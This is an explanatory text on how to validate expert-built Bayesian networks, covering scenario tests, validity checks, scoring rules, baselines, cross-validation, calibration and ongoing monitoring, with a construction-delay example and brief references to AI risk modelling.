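### A test that exposed bad tables

In the scenario tests at the Brazilian software laboratory, the ranked nodes networks usually failed to give low ratings to options that the experts expected to have low value. According to the results that Perkusich and colleagues list, the experts expected high value in six of the 15 scenarios and low value in the other nine. The networks matched their expectations in all six high-value scenarios but only two of the nine low-value ones. When the researchers entered features and designs from past meetings, these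 networks gave every one a 0.0% chance of low value, so a team can't use such a network to identify weak ideas.

Counting matches would have partly hidden this, because the ranked nodes network for features matched four of seven expectations, and a network that always output "high" would have matched the same four. None of the 15 scenarios had an expected result of "medium", so the tests also provide little evidence about ordinary options.

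The experts who helped build the networks also supplied the expectations, and Perkusich and colleagues point out that the scenarios were not an independent test set. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. If a table gives results the experts did not expect, it has a fault somewhere, because it is supposed to represent their judgement. Results that match their expectations may only reproduce their errors.

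### Seven kinds of validity

Pitchforth and Mengersen organise such checks with a scheme from psychometrics, the field that designs tests for qualities nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. They check a network's graph, choice of states, probabilities and overall behaviour for seven kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | A question for the building network |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Does it fit with existing research on construction delays? |
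| Face | Do people in the industry find it reasonable? |
| Content | Does it include all the relevant causes and every possible state? |
| Concurrent | If another network also covers permit delays, does that part behave in the same way? |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar problems, such as delays to road works? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of unrelated problems, such as school attendance? |
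| Predictive | Does it behave as real projects do? |

Some of the questions catch simple mistakes. Pitchforth and Mengersen give the example of a variable whose two states are "above twelve people" and "below twelve people", which leaves out exactly twelve. They recommend checking the graph, the states and the probabilities before the network's behaviour, because a fault in any of them can produce a wrong forecast.

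In one validation framework, validity is a matter of accumulating evidence, and no single test settles it. Face validity is the weakest evidence in this framework. Agreement with other models is also limited evidence, since two networks can take the same wrong figure from the same publication, and a new network may differ from older ones because it is better. The framework was still a proposal in 2013 and had not yet been fully applied to the airport network.

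Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, suggest two ways to test a network in a field with no suitable outcome data. To test concurrent validity, they would compare the network's results with those of exercises in which testers deliberately attack a system. To test predictive validity, they would give the network the data available before a recent attack and check whether it predicts the attack. They propose both tests for future research and report no results.

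### Reviewers who did not supply the numbers

Modellers often ask the experts who filled in a table whether it looks right. Pitchforth and Mengersen warn that experts very rarely disagree with their own judgement, so their approval adds almost nothing. Dividing the experts into two groups at the start is better, with one group supplying the numbers and the other reviewing them. If there are too few experts for that, each can review a part of the network that someone else filled in, or try to criticise their own answers as a rival would.

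Reviewers can also take a blind test. The modeller shows them several versions of a row, only one of which came from the first group, and asks which is right. With five versions, a reviewer who is guessing has a 20% chance of choosing the original. If eight reviewers were all guessing, there would be only about a 1% chance that five or more would choose it. Such a result shows that other people in the field share the first group's view, but the whole field can still be wrong.

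### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

When projects finish, the firm can grade its forecasts with a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability of finishing late and the outcome, which counts as 1 for late and 0 for on time. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. These are the scores for three projects, using the first expert's table:

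| Project | Probability of late | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.10 | on time | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| Row 5 | 0.40 | late | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| Row 7 | 0.65 | late | 0.123 | 0.431 |
| Average | | | 0.164 | 0.484 |

For comparison, a forecast of 0.23 for every project, the share of late projects in the archive, would average 0.413 and 1.067.

Both rules reward honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports q, the expected Brier score is

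p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. The logarithmic score has the same property.

The two rules differ most when an outcome given a probability of 0 occurs. If row 1 gave late completion a probability of 0 and one of its projects finished late, the Brier score for that project would be 1, the worst possible. The logarithmic score would be infinite, and so would the average, even if the other 999 forecasts were excellent. Some software avoids this by replacing zeros with an arbitrary small number. The late project then scores 6.9 if the replacement is 0.001 and 13.8 if it is 0.000001, which changes the average over 30 projects by 0.23. A modeller should treat an infinite score as a reason to correct the table and then test the corrected table on new cases.

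Accuracy, the share of cases in which the more probable outcome occurred, is easier to explain but often misleading. The contractor has a 0.6% chance of going bankrupt during a project, so a forecaster who always predicts "no bankruptcy" will be right 99.4% of the time without ever giving a warning.

### Baselines

A score means little until the firm compares it with the score of a simpler forecast. The obvious baselines are the overall rate, a plain regression equation, and the same network with uniform tables, which give every state in a row the same probability. The regression used here has no interactions and matches the expert's answers for no troubles and for single troubles. Suppose the first expert's table is exactly right. Over a very large number of projects, the scores would then be as follows.

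| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with the correct table | 78% | 0.155 | 0.478 |
| Logistic regression | 78% | 0.155 | 0.479 |
| Overall rate (25%) | 75% | 0.186 | 0.559 |
| Network with uniform tables | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Even a perfect table is only three percentage points more accurate than always predicting "on time". Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.40 also count the same when measuring accuracy, although the difference would matter to a firm deciding how much money to set aside.

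If a network clearly fails to predict better than the overall rate, its tables either don't separate risky projects from safe ones or exaggerate the differences between them. Failing to beat uniform tables is worse, because the firm would have predicted better by assuming it knew nothing. The cause is usually a set of extreme probabilities that are wrong.

Failing to beat a regression is less serious. In the example, the network and the regression score almost equally because they differ mainly in rare rows. The firm could use the regression for routine forecasts and keep the network for questions the regression can't answer, such as why a project finished late. But the firm couldn't use the scores to justify the time its expert spent on the other four rows.

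### How much 30 projects can show

To compare two forecasts, the firm calculates the difference between their Brier scores for each project and averages these differences. The standard error of the average is

standard deviation of the differences / √(number of projects)

The difference in score between the correct table and the overall rate averages 0.031 per project, with a standard deviation of about 0.154. With 30 projects, the standard error is 0.154 / √30 = 0.028, so a typical 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.09, which includes zero. The correct table has roughly a one in seven chance of scoring worse than the overall rate on 30 projects.

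The firm would need about 200 projects for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and thousands to distinguish the correct table from the regression. A small test can still reveal a terrible network, but it can't show that a network is good or which of two reasonable ones is better.

### Keeping the test cases separate

These scores are trustworthy only if the test cases played no part in filling the tables. The simplest safeguard is to hold some cases out. With 60 complete records, the firm might fill the tables from 40 and test them on 20, but that leaves too few cases for either task. Cross-validation uses all 60 records for both. The firm divides the projects into five groups of 12, fills the tables from four groups, forecasts the fifth, and repeats this until it has forecast every group. Each project's forecast then comes from tables filled without that project's data.

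Within each round, the modeller has to repeat every choice that depends on the data, including how much to smooth the counts and which parents to drop. Projects that share a contractor belong in the same group. Otherwise, the tables can reflect that contractor's habits from one project and seem to predict them in another.

A table that comes entirely from experts doesn't need to be divided in this way. The firm can test it on all 60 projects, as long as the experts neither consulted those records nor worked on the projects. Sorting the forecasts into groups gives the points for a calibration plot, which has the average forecast on one axis and the observed share on the other:

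| Rows | Projects | Average forecast | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 12 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 4, 6 and 7 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and these are all close to it. But the last point is based on only five projects, three of which were late, and that is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Row 8 has no point on the plot.

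If the firm tunes the tables to improve their score on the test cases, that score is no longer a fair test. Suppose the firm tries 20 versions of a table on the same 30 projects, and none is really better than the overall rate. If their chance errors were independent and had the standard error of 0.028, the best version would appear to beat the overall rate by about 0.05, which is more than a perfect table's real advantage. It is sensible to correct a network after a failed test, as the oesophageal cancer team did, but the firm then needs new cases to measure the improvement.

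Cases from the same archive also share its peculiarities, so a network can pass cross-validation and still fail on data from elsewhere. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery, gives examples from other kinds of model. Each model's score is how often it ranks a patient who develops the complication above one who does not, and 0.5 is no better than chance. One model's score fell from 0.78 in internal tests to 0.60 on outside data, while another's barely changed, from 0.738 to 0.730. The internal scores alone would not have shown which model would do worse on outside data.

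### How often modellers test their networks

Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment*, reviewed 72 studies and found that a high proportion did not validate their networks. Among those that did, the most common method was comparison with existing models. Many others ran a sensitivity analysis, but most of these used it to find the main causes of a risk, not to check the network. Many teams built their networks with experts or local people but reported no check of whether the results made sense. Only two of the 72 studies reported that their network was already in use.

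Poor reporting makes it hard to judge how often networks are actually tested. Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for papers about Bayesian networks, including a section on evaluation, in *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*. They took 20 to 30 minutes to apply it to a published paper.

Medical prediction models of other kinds have similar gaps. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, a review of models for kidney transplants, found that 70 of 156 reports assessed calibration and 42 tested a model on outside data. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, which covers diabetes in pregnancy, found that only 12 of 103 models had been externally validated. Nine of these validations used earlier or later patients from the same centre, and none of the 12 was done by independent researchers.

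### When outcomes come late or never

Some outcomes arrive too late to help test a network, and others are events that everyone hopes to prevent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that waiting for catastrophes to validate a model of catastrophic risk would defeat the model's purpose. Forecasts of ordinary rare events are also hard to test. If the firm completes 100 projects without a contractor going bankrupt, this fits its forecast of 0.6%, but also any other probability up to about 3%.

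One substitute is to test the network on an earlier period. The firm would fill the tables using only what it knew in, say, 2018, and forecast the projects that followed. This is hard because experts can't forget what happened next, and it is easy to include later information by mistake. At the software laboratory, some of the records that supplied the networks' starting probabilities came from meetings held after the ones the researchers reconstructed, so the researchers call their comparison descriptive. Even a test free of later information can't show that the same relationships will hold under a new permit law.

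The firm can also test intermediate variables, whose outcomes arrive sooner. It will know within months whether its forecasts of permit delays are calibrated. Good calibration would support the permit table but leave the child node's table untested, so the network could forecast delays perfectly and still get their effect on the finish date wrong. For risks from AI, the workshop report suggests controlled experiments, such as measuring how much access to an AI model helps novice hackers with a set task. The modeller should compare the result with the network's estimate before adding it to the network, because afterwards the result can no longer test it.

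Similar events offer a third kind of evidence. The firm could test its bankruptcy forecast on smaller financial failures, such as missed payments to suppliers. Good forecasts of missed payments would show that the network can identify contractors in difficulty, but not how many of those contractors go on to fail, and the bankruptcy forecast depends on that proportion.

If none of these tests is possible, separate teams can build networks independently and compare them. The workshop report notes that two models may give different estimates of the size of a risk but the same result for which precaution would reduce it most. That may be enough to choose a precaution, but not to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the teams relied on the same experts or publications.

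### Rules for a network in use

Once a network is in use, each finished project can serve as a test case if the firm recorded the network's forecast before the outcome was known. The firm should score that forecast before adding the project to the counts for its row of the table, which also include the imaginary cases that represent the expert's opinion.

The firm should also record what it did in response to each forecast. If it replaces the contractor whenever the forecast risk of delay exceeds 60%, many of those projects will finish on time, and the network will seem to overestimate the risk because the replacements prevented delays.

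Routine updating assumes that the conditions the table describes haven't changed. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that important new evidence should trigger a review, and that a fixed timetable alone isn't enough. They also suggested listing the assumptions and evidence behind each number, so that the model's maintainers can see which numbers a change affects. For the building firm, a new permit law would be a reason to question the experts again and give the old cases less weight. A surprising run of results would be another. If the 0.40 in row 5 were right, 13 or more of the next 20 projects would finish late only about 2% of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation for such a result.

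*Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, a textbook chapter, also recommends some practices from software engineering. People in the organisation who did not build the network should try it before its intended users do. The modeller should keep every version and record the reasons for important decisions. After each change, the modeller should repeat the earlier tests, since correcting one table can spoil a forecast that used to be right. If the organisation hires an outside auditor, the workshop participants' advice on conflicts of interest implies that it should not choose a company that also helps to build or maintain the network.
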